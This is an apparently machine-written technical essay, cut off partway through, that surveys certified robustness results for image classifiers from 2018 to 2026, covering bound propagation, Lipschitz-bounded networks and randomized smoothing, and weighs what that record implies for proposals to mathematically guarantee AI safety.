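# What the scaling record of certified robustness implies for provable AI safety

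## What a robustness certificate proves and what guaranteed safe AI asks for

In certified robustness, researchers prove that a classifier will give the same answer when its input changes by less than a stated amount. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for mathematically guaranteeing that advanced AI systems will not cause specified harms. Robustness researchers have measured their results on shared benchmarks since about 2018, which gives them the longest quantitative record of proofs about trained neural networks. The safety proposals are far more ambitious, but this record is relevant to judging their prospects.

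### Adversarial examples

An image classifier takes in pixel values, scores each class it knows, and answers with the class that scores highest. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added to a photograph a pattern that changed each value by only 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. No viewer could see the difference, but the network, GoogLeNet, changed its answer from "panda" to "gibbon" (labels from the 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, which reproduces the picture). Such an image is called an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong.

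Goodfellow and colleagues calculated the noise-like pattern by working out, for every pixel, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, and then moving every pixel by the same small step ε in the harmful direction. They explained that such a small step is enough because its effects add up across many inputs. If a unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size m, moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the sum by ε × m × n. A colour photograph can have 150,000 input values, so with weights of about 0.01, a step of 0.007 shifts the sum by 10.5. Random noise of the same size shifts it much less because the changes mostly cancel out.

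Training on adversarial examples helps. In one experiment on handwritten digits, it cut the error rate on such inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. But a figure like that measures resistance to one attack, and a stronger attack may still succeed. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) notes that other researchers broke many of the defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference soon after the acceptances were announced. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a strong attack on a small network, run for 200 steps and restarted ten times, found no alteration within the allowed size that changed the network's answer for an image of an eight. Exhaustive search then found one that the network read as a two.

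### What a certificate states

A proof needs an exact definition of "slightly". Researchers usually measure the size of a change with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. The norm ball of radius ε around an input x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness steps (the whole range), a hundred pixels by 25 steps each, or a thousand by 8.

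In the notation of Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, lightly simplified, a classifier f is ε-robust at x if

for every x′: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⟹ f(x′) = f(x).

A certificate is a checkable argument that a stated property holds. Here the property is that every input within ε of x gets the same label as x. Testing can't establish this because there are too many inputs to check. If each of an image's 150,000 values can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are already 3 to the power of 150,000 different images within ε of x.

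*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, describes certification as a minimisation problem. The goal is to find the smallest lead that the correct class has over each rival anywhere in the ball. If all of these smallest leads are positive, the network is robust at x. An attacker works on the same problem by looking for one point in the ball where a lead is negative.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a property. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if an adversarial example exists whenever it fails to prove robustness. Every user of certificates needs soundness, but completeness is hard to achieve. Brau and colleagues recount a proof by Katz and colleagues that complete verification of ordinary networks is NP-complete, which means that the worst-case running time of every known method grows faster than any polynomial in the size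 of the problem. Most verifiers for larger networks are therefore sound but incomplete, and their only error is to return "unknown" for some inputs at which the network is robust.

A certificate proves stability, which is weaker than correctness. If a classifier confidently mislabels a panda as a gibbon, a valid certificate may prove that it gives the same wrong label throughout the norm ball. The standard measure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that the label stays the same throughout the ball. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly.

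Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still gets right after the strongest known attacks. The usual test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) runs them one after another, each on the images that the previous ones failed to break. Because attacks can miss adversarial examples, empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower bound. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 test images right, AutoAttack breaks 200 of those, and a verifier proves 600 robust. Clean accuracy is 90%, empirical robust accuracy is 70%, and certified accuracy is 60%, so true robust accuracy lies between 60% and 70%. The gap may include images that an undiscovered attack would break, as well as robust images that the verifier is too crude to certify. Certified accuracy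 thus depends on both the model and the verifier, and a better verifier can raise it without any change to the model.

### How the three families of certificate work

Bound propagation pushes the whole ball through the network instead of a single input. In the simplest version, which Gowal and colleagues studied, the verifier starts with a range for each pixel, from x − ε to x + ε, and computes layer by layer a range that must contain every value each unit can take. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The midpoints give 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. The half-widths, ignoring the minus sign, give 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. At the last layer, the proof succeeds if the lowest possible score of the right class is higher than the highest possible score of every rival. The whole procedure takes about as much computation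 as running the network twice.

These boxes of ranges are a relaxation, meaning a simpler set that contains everything the network can do. They also contain combinations of values that no real input produces, which is why a verifier can answer "unknown" about a robust input. More elaborate verifiers use tighter shapes than boxes, or split the problem into cases and bound each one. Because boxes are quick to compute, developers can also calculate the proved worst case during training and penalise it, which is called certified training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that ordinary adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case error, while certified training minimises an upper bound.

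Lipschitz-bounded networks rest on a limit to how fast the scores can change. A network F has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves the vector of scores by more than L times that distance. The margin at x is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved that, for ℓ2 distance, no change smaller than

margin / (√2 × L)

can alter the answer. The √2 appears because the quickest way to close the gap is to lower the top score and raise its rival at the same time. With scores of 3.0 and 1.6 and L = 1, the certified radius is 1.4 / 1.41, or about 0.99. The formula is only useful if L is known and small. The constants of successive layers multiply, so designers commonly build networks from layers whose constant is at most 1, which keeps the product at 1 or below however deep the network goes. They then train for large margins. The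 certificate comes almost free, since the margin is available as soon as the network has made its prediction. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, have built such networks with one to two billion parameters.

Randomized smoothing puts a new classifier on top of the old one. To classify an image, it adds random Gaussian noise to many copies, asks the base network for a label on each, and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that the base network gives the top label on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed answer cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

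R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve: Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64, which covers a change of about 16 brightness steps in each of a hundred pixels.

The proof works by finding the worst case among all base classifiers that give the top label 90% of the time under noise, meaning the one whose majority label is easiest to change by shifting the image. That classifier divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even then, the top label keeps its majority until the shift reaches 0.64. The proof uses no property of the base network except the 90% figure, so the method works on a network of any size or design and needs no access to its weights.

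Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Sampling also limits the certified radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, we can conclude only that p_A exceeds about 0.99993, so the certified radius stops near 3.8σ even if the classifier would never change its answer. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, put the normal requirement at 10,000 to 100,000 samples per input.

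Bound propagation and Lipschitz bounds give deterministic guarantees, so if the mathematics and the code are right, there are no exceptions inside the ball. Smoothing certificates hold with high probability. Cohen and colleagues set the chance of a wrong certificate at no more than 0.1%, which means at most ten expected errors in 10,000 attempts. That chance comes from the verifier's random draws, which must be independent of the input under Li and colleagues' definition, so an attacker cannot raise it by choosing a different image.

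The families also differ in what their proofs cover. Bound propagation and Lipschitz bounds are forms of weight-level verification, which proves a property of a trained network by reasoning about its parameters over a whole set of inputs. A smoothing certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, and the base network inside it may be as easy to fool as before.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the safety proposals their common name and definition. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Christian Szegedy, and Szegedy had also co-written the panda paper ten years earlier. The paper's complaint about current safety practice resembles the one that started certified robustness. Testers can show that a system is unsafe by finding a failure, but if they find none, a better search might still have found one.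 The paper gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated over several months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

A guaranteed safe AI system, on their definition, comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that three components produce together:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
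- The verifier shows how far the system satisfies the specification, relative to the world model.

Under the same definition, the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much.

An appendix makes this more formal. The AI system is a policy, a rule that gives probabilities for the system's next action based on everything it has observed and done so far. The world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the modellers may not know the right probabilities. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number.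 The system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

One of the paper's examples is an AI system that screens DNA synthesis requests. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxins and to accept beneficial ones. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. For each sequence, the system must verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound.

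A robustness certificate has two of the three components, a specification (the one-line formula above) and a verifier. It has no world model, because its claim does not extend beyond the network's output. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that without a world model, one can only verify relations between inputs and outputs, whereas the harms they care about are outcomes.

They also grade verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10:

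| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc testing |
| 2 | A standardised set of tests |
| 3 | Test templates that a program fills in at random |
| 4 | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | The same search, using the system's internal states as well |
| 6 | Sampling that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
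| 7 | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | Level 7, with a known bound on how much remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" classes only levels 8 to 10 of its verifier scale as giving strong guarantees. AutoAttack is a standardised test that exploits the network's internals, which puts it somewhere between levels 2 and 5. A deterministic robustness certificate fits the wording of level 9, and a smoothing certificate arguably does too, since its chance of error has a proved upper bound. Judged by the verifier alone, robustness researchers already work at the level that the safety proposals call for, but the property they verify is much narrower than the one the proposals require.

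The definition leaves open what the verifier examines. Dalrymple and colleagues take no position on how developers produce the AI system, and they accept a guarantee about either the system or its output. A guarantee about the system could mean weight-level verification of the kind robustness researchers practise. A guarantee about the output means output-level verification, which checks one proposed output, plan or program before anyone uses it, whatever system produced it. The DNA example can work this way, with a check on each sequence before the synthesiser makes it, so nobody needs to prove anything about the network that proposed the sequence.

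### The question

A robustness certificate proves that a classifier gives the same label to every input within ε of x. A full safety guarantee would prove that in every situation the world model allows, the probability of the system violating the specification stays below an agreed bound. Both claims must hold for every case in a set, and both concern a system whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Does the difficulty of proving the first predict the difficulty of proving the second?

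The record has three possible readings. It may be a proof of concept, because researchers have proved "for every" claims about trained networks and extended them to larger ones, so broader claims could follow. It may be a warning, because if such a narrow property has been this hard to prove, one as broad as the absence of harm will be much harder. Or it may be irrelevant, because the safety proposals would verify other properties by other means, often by checking the network's outputs instead of its weights.

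## Certified accuracy from 2018 to 2026

How well each reading fits depends partly on how fast certified accuracy has risen, which varies greatly by type of certificate. The best deterministic results for ℓ∞ have risen by about one percentage point a year since 2018. For ℓ2, Lipschitz-bounded networks have gained about four points a year on small images since 2021 and have grown to two billion parameters. Randomized smoothing still has the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet, but most of its gains came before 2023.

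### Deterministic certificates for ℓ∞

Most of this work uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 images set aside for testing. The standard radii are 2/255 and 8/255, meaning an attacker may change each pixel value by up to two or eight brightness steps out of 255. A classifier that always gave the same answer would be perfectly robust but correct on only 10% of the test images.

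In October 2018, Gowal and colleagues certified 32.04% of the test images at 8/255, up from the previous best of 21.78%. They used interval bound propagation, the method that pushes boxes through the network. They also trained the first provably robust network for ImageNet, with the photographs shrunk to 64×64 pixels. Its certified accuracy was 6.13% at 1/255, where always giving the same answer would score 0.1%.

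Melis and colleagues published the AD-CERT method in June 2026 and compared it with the main methods since 2018. Most of the older figures in their comparison come from *CTBENCH* (2024). Mao, Balauca and Vechev used this code library to retrain earlier methods under common settings, generally with better results than the original papers reported. The comparison includes TinyImageNet, a dataset of 64×64 photographs in 200 classes. Each cell below gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, in per cent. In the last row, the second figure is instead accuracy under AutoAttack.

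| Method | CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | TinyImageNet at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation (2018), retrained | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| SortNet (2022) | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |
| SABR (2023) | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| MTL-IBP (2024) | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| AD-CERT (2026) | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
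| Adversarial training only, no certificate | 88.67 / 72.41 | 73.55 / 41.99 | 46.78 / 33.16 |

Methods since 2023 combine certified training with adversarial training. SABR computes boxes for a small region around an adversarial example instead of the whole norm ball. MTL-IBP adds the error on an adversarial example to the worst-case error that the boxes allow. AD-CERT trains a student network to give, on adversarial examples, the same probabilities that a teacher network gives on the unaltered images. The teacher is the same size and has had ordinary adversarial training. A second term in the student's training penalises the worst case from the boxes, with a weight on CIFAR-10 of only 1% at 2/255 but 50% at 8/255. None of these training targets is still a proved upper bound on the error, but the certificates are sound because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

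In the roughly 7.7 years from October 2018 to June 2026, certified accuracy rose by 9.1 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, or 1.2 points a year, and by 8.4 points on TinyImageNet, or 1.1 a year, if we start from the retrained version of interval bound propagation. The gains came in bursts. Most of the rise at 2/255 had happened by 2023, and AD-CERT is only 1.5 points above SABR. The biggest step on TinyImageNet was between 2023 and 2024.

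Progress at 8/255 has been much slower. Ordinary networks rose from the 32.04% that Gowal and colleagues reported to 35.84%, or half a point a year. Interval bound propagation itself reached 35.28% when retrained with better settings, so nearly eight years of new training methods have added 0.56 points. The exception is SortNet, a Lipschitz-bounded network designed for the ℓ∞ norm. It reached 40.39% in 2022, and extra training data took it to 41.78% in 2024. Including SortNet, the gain at 8/255 since 2018 is 9.7 points, or 1.3 a year. But SortNet is well behind the other recent methods at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, so it hasn't replaced them.

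Some differences between methods are too small to mean much. Melis and colleagues trained three methods at 8/255 with three random seeds each. AD-CERT averaged 35.78% and MTL-IBP 35.05%, a smaller gap than the ±0.90 variation in MTL-IBP's results across seeds. Results also depend on who does the training. CC-DIST, another method from 2026 that learns from a teacher, scored 64.60% at 2/255 when its author trained it and 59.80% when Melis and colleagues trained it in their own set-up.

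The networks have barely grown since 2018. AD-CERT uses CNN7, which has seven convolutional and linear layers, because most papers in the field use it and earlier work found that it outperformed the alternatives. The largest network that Gowal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 in 2018 also had seven layers, with 17 million parameters. Even at this size, on part of one A100 graphics processor, AD-CERT took about seven hours to train for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and the verifier then took three days to process the test images.

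The last row of the table shows what networks of the same size achieve without certificates. At 8/255, the teacher has a clean accuracy of 73.55% and an accuracy of 41.99% under AutoAttack. The student has a clean accuracy of 53.69%, with 36.69% under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified. The verifier therefore certifies nearly every image that the attacks fail to break, but the student's clean accuracy is about 20 points lower than the teacher's. The teacher is practically impossible to certify. Melis and colleagues gave the verifier 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten images, and it proved none of them robust. The teachers are also small, and adversarial training benefits from larger networks and more data, so the best empirical results at these radii are higher than those in the table.

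On MNIST, an easier task that uses images of handwritten digits, a model can be certified with almost no loss of accuracy. Gowal and colleagues certified 91.95% of the test images at a radius of 0.3 in 2018, and AD-CERT certifies 93.98%. That is slightly higher than its teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack (93.83%), and the student's clean accuracy is only 0.58 points below the teacher's.

### Lipschitz-bounded networks for ℓ2

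Certified accuracy has risen much faster for ℓ2. The usual radii on CIFAR-10 are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, the best network from 2021 certifies 62.6% of test images at 36/255, and networks from 2022 and 2023 certify up to 64.8%. LiResNet reached 69.8% in 2024 and BRONet 70.6% in 2025. LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues published in January 2026, certifies 73.2% when trained on the original images alone. With extra images from a generative model, it certifies 81.7% at a clean accuracy of 92.7%. Its certified accuracy is 19 points above the best 2021 result, a rise of roughly four points a year. The same network certifies 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

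Until recently, these networks were small and gained little from growing. Most had no more than 32 million parameters. One design, SLL, reached 1.1 billion parameters on TinyImageNet in 2023, but its certified accuracy was only 23.2% at 36/255, while BRONet later reached 29.0% with 75 million. Their layers made these networks hard to scale. A Lipschitz certificate is useful only if the bound for the whole network is close to its true Lipschitz constant, and the best way to ensure that is to use orthogonal matrices. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so each layer's Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. Ordinary training steps make the matrices non-orthogonal, so earlier designs rebuilt each matrix from other parameters at every step, which required compute-heavy operations such as matrix inversion.

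LipNeXt avoids most of this cost by changing each matrix only in ways that keep it orthogonal. The training program multiplies the current matrix X by the exponential of a small matrix A, which it chooses so that exp(A) is itself a rotation. An exact matrix exponential is slow to compute, but large networks train with small steps, and for a small A a few terms are enough:

exp(A) ≈ I + A + A²/2.

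The program adds one or two more terms when A is larger. The leftover errors would build up, so once per pass through the training data the program replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one.

The network must also combine information from neighbouring parts of the image. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution applied separately to each channel preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image, possibly flipping its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead of convolutions. It moves a quarter of its channels by one position, with a sixteenth of the channels going in each of four directions, and uses the orthogonal matrices to combine the information. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

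This made it practical to train much larger networks. On eight H100 processors, a LipNeXt network with one billion parameters takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, while BRONet, with 86 million parameters, takes 10.5 minutes. The ImageNet results are below, again with clean accuracy first and certified accuracy second. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt network for each radius.

| Network | Parameters | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
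|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 / 37.6 | not reported |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3 / 40.7 | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

At radius 1, the larger LipNeXt network is 8.2 points ahead of LiResNet in certified accuracy, but LiResNet is about 40 times smaller. At radius 36/255, LipNeXt is 3.6 points ahead of BRONet when neither uses generated images. With generated images, BRONet comes within half a point of LipNeXt, which might also improve with them, as it did on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy has grown faster than certified accuracy. At radius 1, LiResNet classifies 18.8% of images correctly and can certify three quarters of those, while LipNeXt classifies 41.0% correctly and can certify a little over half. Hu and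 colleagues don't report accuracy under attack, so the only known upper limit on LipNeXt's true robust accuracy is its clean accuracy.

Hu and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested them at radius 1. They widened a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels in four steps, each of which roughly doubled the parameters. Certified accuracy rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, by between 1.6 and 2.0 points at each step, with no sign of levelling off. Clean accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7%. Extra depth helped less. At a width of 2,048 channels, going from 16 to 32 layers added 1.5 points of certified accuracy, going to 64 added another 0.7, and 128 added nothing more. Among networks with one billion parameters, the one with 32 layers did best.

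Certified accuracy in this family improves with scale, but slowly. On the full ImageNet, doubling the network from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 percentage points at radius 1. At that rate, reaching 50% would take about 21 more doublings, or roughly two million times as many parameters. This suggests that large gains will have to come from better designs or training as well as from size, though two results are too few for a reliable forecast.

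### More training data

In 2024, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues tested whether extra training images would help certified methods as much as they had helped adversarial training (*On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*). For four Lipschitz-bounded designs, two for each norm, they added between 50,000 and 10 million generated images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 real training images. The generated images came from a diffusion model, which produces pictures by removing noise, trained only on those real images.

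All four designs improved. SortNet reached the 41.78% at 8/255 mentioned above, 1.39 points better than the previous best. LOT, an ℓ2 design, reached 69.05% at 36/255. Some of the gain came from relaxing other precautions. SortNet normally trains with dropout, which switches off random units so that the network doesn't memorise its training images. Removing dropout lowered its certified accuracy on the original data but raised it slightly with generated data.

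But the gains almost stopped at one million generated images, whatever the size of the network. By contrast, Gowal, Rebuffi and others found in 2021 that two adversarially trained networks gained 2.65 and 2.52 points of empirical robust accuracy when the number of generated images rose from one million to 100 million. Altstidl and colleagues suggest that Lipschitz-bounded networks close the gap between training and test accuracy sooner, so further images help little. They conclude that certified robustness is considerably harder to scale than empirical robustness, because once more data stops helping, only larger networks and better algorithms can improve it. They also tried a method based on bound propagation, which performed much worse with the extra images.

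This comparison has limits. Altstidl and colleagues stopped at 10 million images, a tenth of the largest number used in the adversarial training experiments. They could run each configuration only once, and they estimate that changing the random seed or learning-rate schedule can move certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Their longest training runs were also nearly always their best, so some of the networks might have improved with more training.

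LipNeXt has since tested larger networks. When training included generated images, doubling the network from 256 to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.2% to 81.7% at a radius of 36/255, but only from 54.9% to 55.8% at 108/255. Without generated images, going from 64 to 256 million parameters lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, because the larger network overfitted the small training set.

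### Randomized smoothing on ImageNet

Smoothing produced useful ImageNet certificates years before deterministic methods did. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1. Better training raised the figure at a radius of 1 to about 45% over the next few years.

The next big improvement came from denoising. A smoothed classifier's accuracy is limited by how well its base network classifies very noisy images, and ordinary networks do this badly. Carlini and colleagues put a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier to clean up each noisy copy first. Both parts can be existing models trained for other purposes. The proof needs no changes because the denoiser and classifier together count as one base network.

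*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists certified accuracy at radius 1 as 54.3% for this approach and 67.0% for DensePure, another method that uses diffusion models. DensePure, from 2022, still had the highest score in the paper's May 2026 list. The paper's own method scores 45.7%, but it doesn't belong in this record because it uses an estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant, and a certificate needs a proved upper bound.

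These certificates take a long time to compute. Emmanouilidis and colleagues timed the method of Carlini and colleagues at 25.6 minutes per ImageNet image and DensePure at 36.5 minutes. At 25.6 minutes each, the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would take one machine almost two and a half years. Hu and colleagues note that most studies of smoothing therefore test at most 1,000 images. With that many images, chance can move a result near 50% by about three percentage points in either direction.

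In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) give more detail on how the result depends on the amount of noise. For each certificate, they passed 10,000 noisy copies through a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. The column for radius 0 is the closest to clean accuracy.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
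|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues' method, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Carlini and colleagues' method, σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Dual smoothing, σ chosen for each image | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. The first row has a zero because sampling limits the radius. With 10,000 copies the limit is about 3.2σ, or 1.6 when σ is 0.5, so no image can have a certificate at radius 2.

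Sun and colleagues developed dual smoothing to get good results at both small and large radii from one system. It uses two smoothed classifiers. The first picks a noise level for the image, and the second classifies the image using that noise level. The original proof assumed the same noise everywhere, but Sun and colleagues proved that the noise level only has to stay constant near the image. The first classifier's certificate establishes this, so the final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii. They also had the proofs formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Dual smoothing extends the range of radii, certifying some images at every radius in the table, and adds about 60% to the running time. But the older method with σ fixed at 0.5 does better at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

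Other work in 2026 has focused on speed. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a method that propagates the noise through a linear approximation of the network around each image. The method certifies CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy.

At radius 1 on ImageNet, smoothing certifies 52.4% of images in the tests by Sun and colleagues, while the largest LipNeXt network certifies 22.4%. Smoothing is also much more accurate on unaltered images, at 74.4% against 41.0%. However, LipNeXt needs one pass through the network instead of 10,000, and its certificates have no sampling error. The two approaches are closer on CIFAR-10, where LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at a radius of 0.42 and the method of Carlini and colleagues certifies 57.0% at 0.5.

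### Comparing radii across norms

A certified accuracy of 52% on ImageNet might seem to show that the field has moved far beyond 36% or 42% on the much simpler CIFAR-10. But the two kinds of figure concern very different sets of changes. Suppose an image consists of d numbers and an attacker moves every one of them by ε. The ℓ2 length of the change is the square root of d × ε², which is

ε × √d.

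An ℓ2 ball of radius R therefore contains every ℓ∞ change of size up to R/√d, but not all larger ones. An ImageNet picture at the usual 224×224 size has three colour values per pixel, so d is 150,528 and √d is about 388. A certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 1 thus covers every ℓ∞ change only up to 1/388, or about 0.66/255, which is less than one brightness step. Covering every change of up to 8/255 at this image size would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2, about six times the largest radius in the smoothing table.

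The same conversion lets us compare methods on CIFAR-10, where an image has only 3,072 numbers and the square root is about 55.4:

- An ℓ2 radius of 108/255 covers ℓ∞ changes of up to 1.95/255, nearly the standard 2/255. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images there, with 512 million parameters and generated training data. AD-CERT certifies 65.08% at 2/255 with seven layers and no generated data, because Melis and colleagues trained it for that norm.
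- An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74. At a radius of 1.75, the dual smoothing system certifies 8.8% of images, which is less than a constant answer would score. SortNet certifies 41.78% at 8/255.

Neither ℓ2 method matches the best ℓ∞ methods at certifying ℓ∞ robustness. The reverse also holds, since an ℓ2 certificate of radius 1 covers a change to a single pixel across its full range, while an ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 does not cover a change of 9/255 to that pixel.

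The conversion also explains some of the difference in pace between the norms. Progress has been fastest at the ℓ2 radius of 36/255, which covers ℓ∞ changes of only 0.65/255 on CIFAR-10 and less than 0.1/255 on ImageNet. The large networks and high accuracies in this record come from problems where the attacker can change each pixel comparatively little. At the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, where the attacker can change pixels the most, the best certified accuracy is below 42%.

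### Certificates for language models

All the results so far are for image classifiers, whose inputs are numbers that can change by small amounts. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token can only be swapped for a different token, so there is no obvious norm ball around a prompt. Language models are also harder to bound. Most use attention, a mechanism that lets each token draw on information from all the others. Hu and colleagues left attention out of LipNeXt because there is no straightforward way to control its Lipschitz constant.

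Smoothing avoids the second problem because it needs only the model's answers. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies it to a language model used to detect attacks in network traffic. The system adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 to numerical features of the traffic. As with images, it certifies that the model's classification stays the same when those features change within an ℓ2 radius. The certificate doesn't cover changes to the wording of a prompt.

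Each certificate uses 200 noisy copies, whereas Cohen and colleagues used 100,000. With 200, even a model that always gave the same answer could be certified only up to a radius of about 1.8σ, or 0.46, at 99.9% confidence. The paper also tests the smoothed model with attacks developed against a different, simpler model. Empirical robustness to these attacks was higher than certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 points on one dataset. Part of that gap arises because empirical robustness is a share of the cases that the model classified correctly before the attack, while certified accuracy is a share of all cases and counts errors and abstentions as failures. An attack designed for the smoothed model might also have succeeded more often.

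## Why proof costs so much accuracy

Certified accuracy is lower than clean accuracy for two reasons. The first is the loss from making a model robust, which equals clean accuracy minus empirical robust accuracy and occurs even if developers never try to prove anything. The second is the loss from requiring proof, which equals empirical robust accuracy minus certified accuracy. This second loss has several causes, and whether safety proofs would run into the same trouble depends on which of those causes also apply to them.

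### The price of robustness and the price of proof

Melis and colleagues trained a teacher and a student on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The adversarially trained teacher's accuracy drops 31.56 points, from 73.55% on clean images to 41.99% under AutoAttack. The verifier can certify almost none of the teacher's answers, which suggests a gap of about 42 points between its accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy. The certified student scores 36.69% under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified, a gap of only 0.85 points.

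Subtracting the student's certified accuracy from the teacher's accuracy under attack gives 6.15 points, a fairer measure of the accuracy lost to proof than either 42 points or 0.85. The 42-point figure is too high because the teacher wasn't trained to be provable, and the 0.85-point figure is too low because training the student to be provable had already lowered its accuracy. The loss also includes clean accuracy, where the student is 19.86 points below the teacher. The table repeats the calculation for other benchmarks, in percentage points.

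| Benchmark | Price of robustness | Price of proof, in robust accuracy | Price of proof, in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST at 0.3 | 5.60 | −0.15 | 0.58 |
| TinyImageNet at 1/255 | 13.62 | 4.97 | 6.72 |
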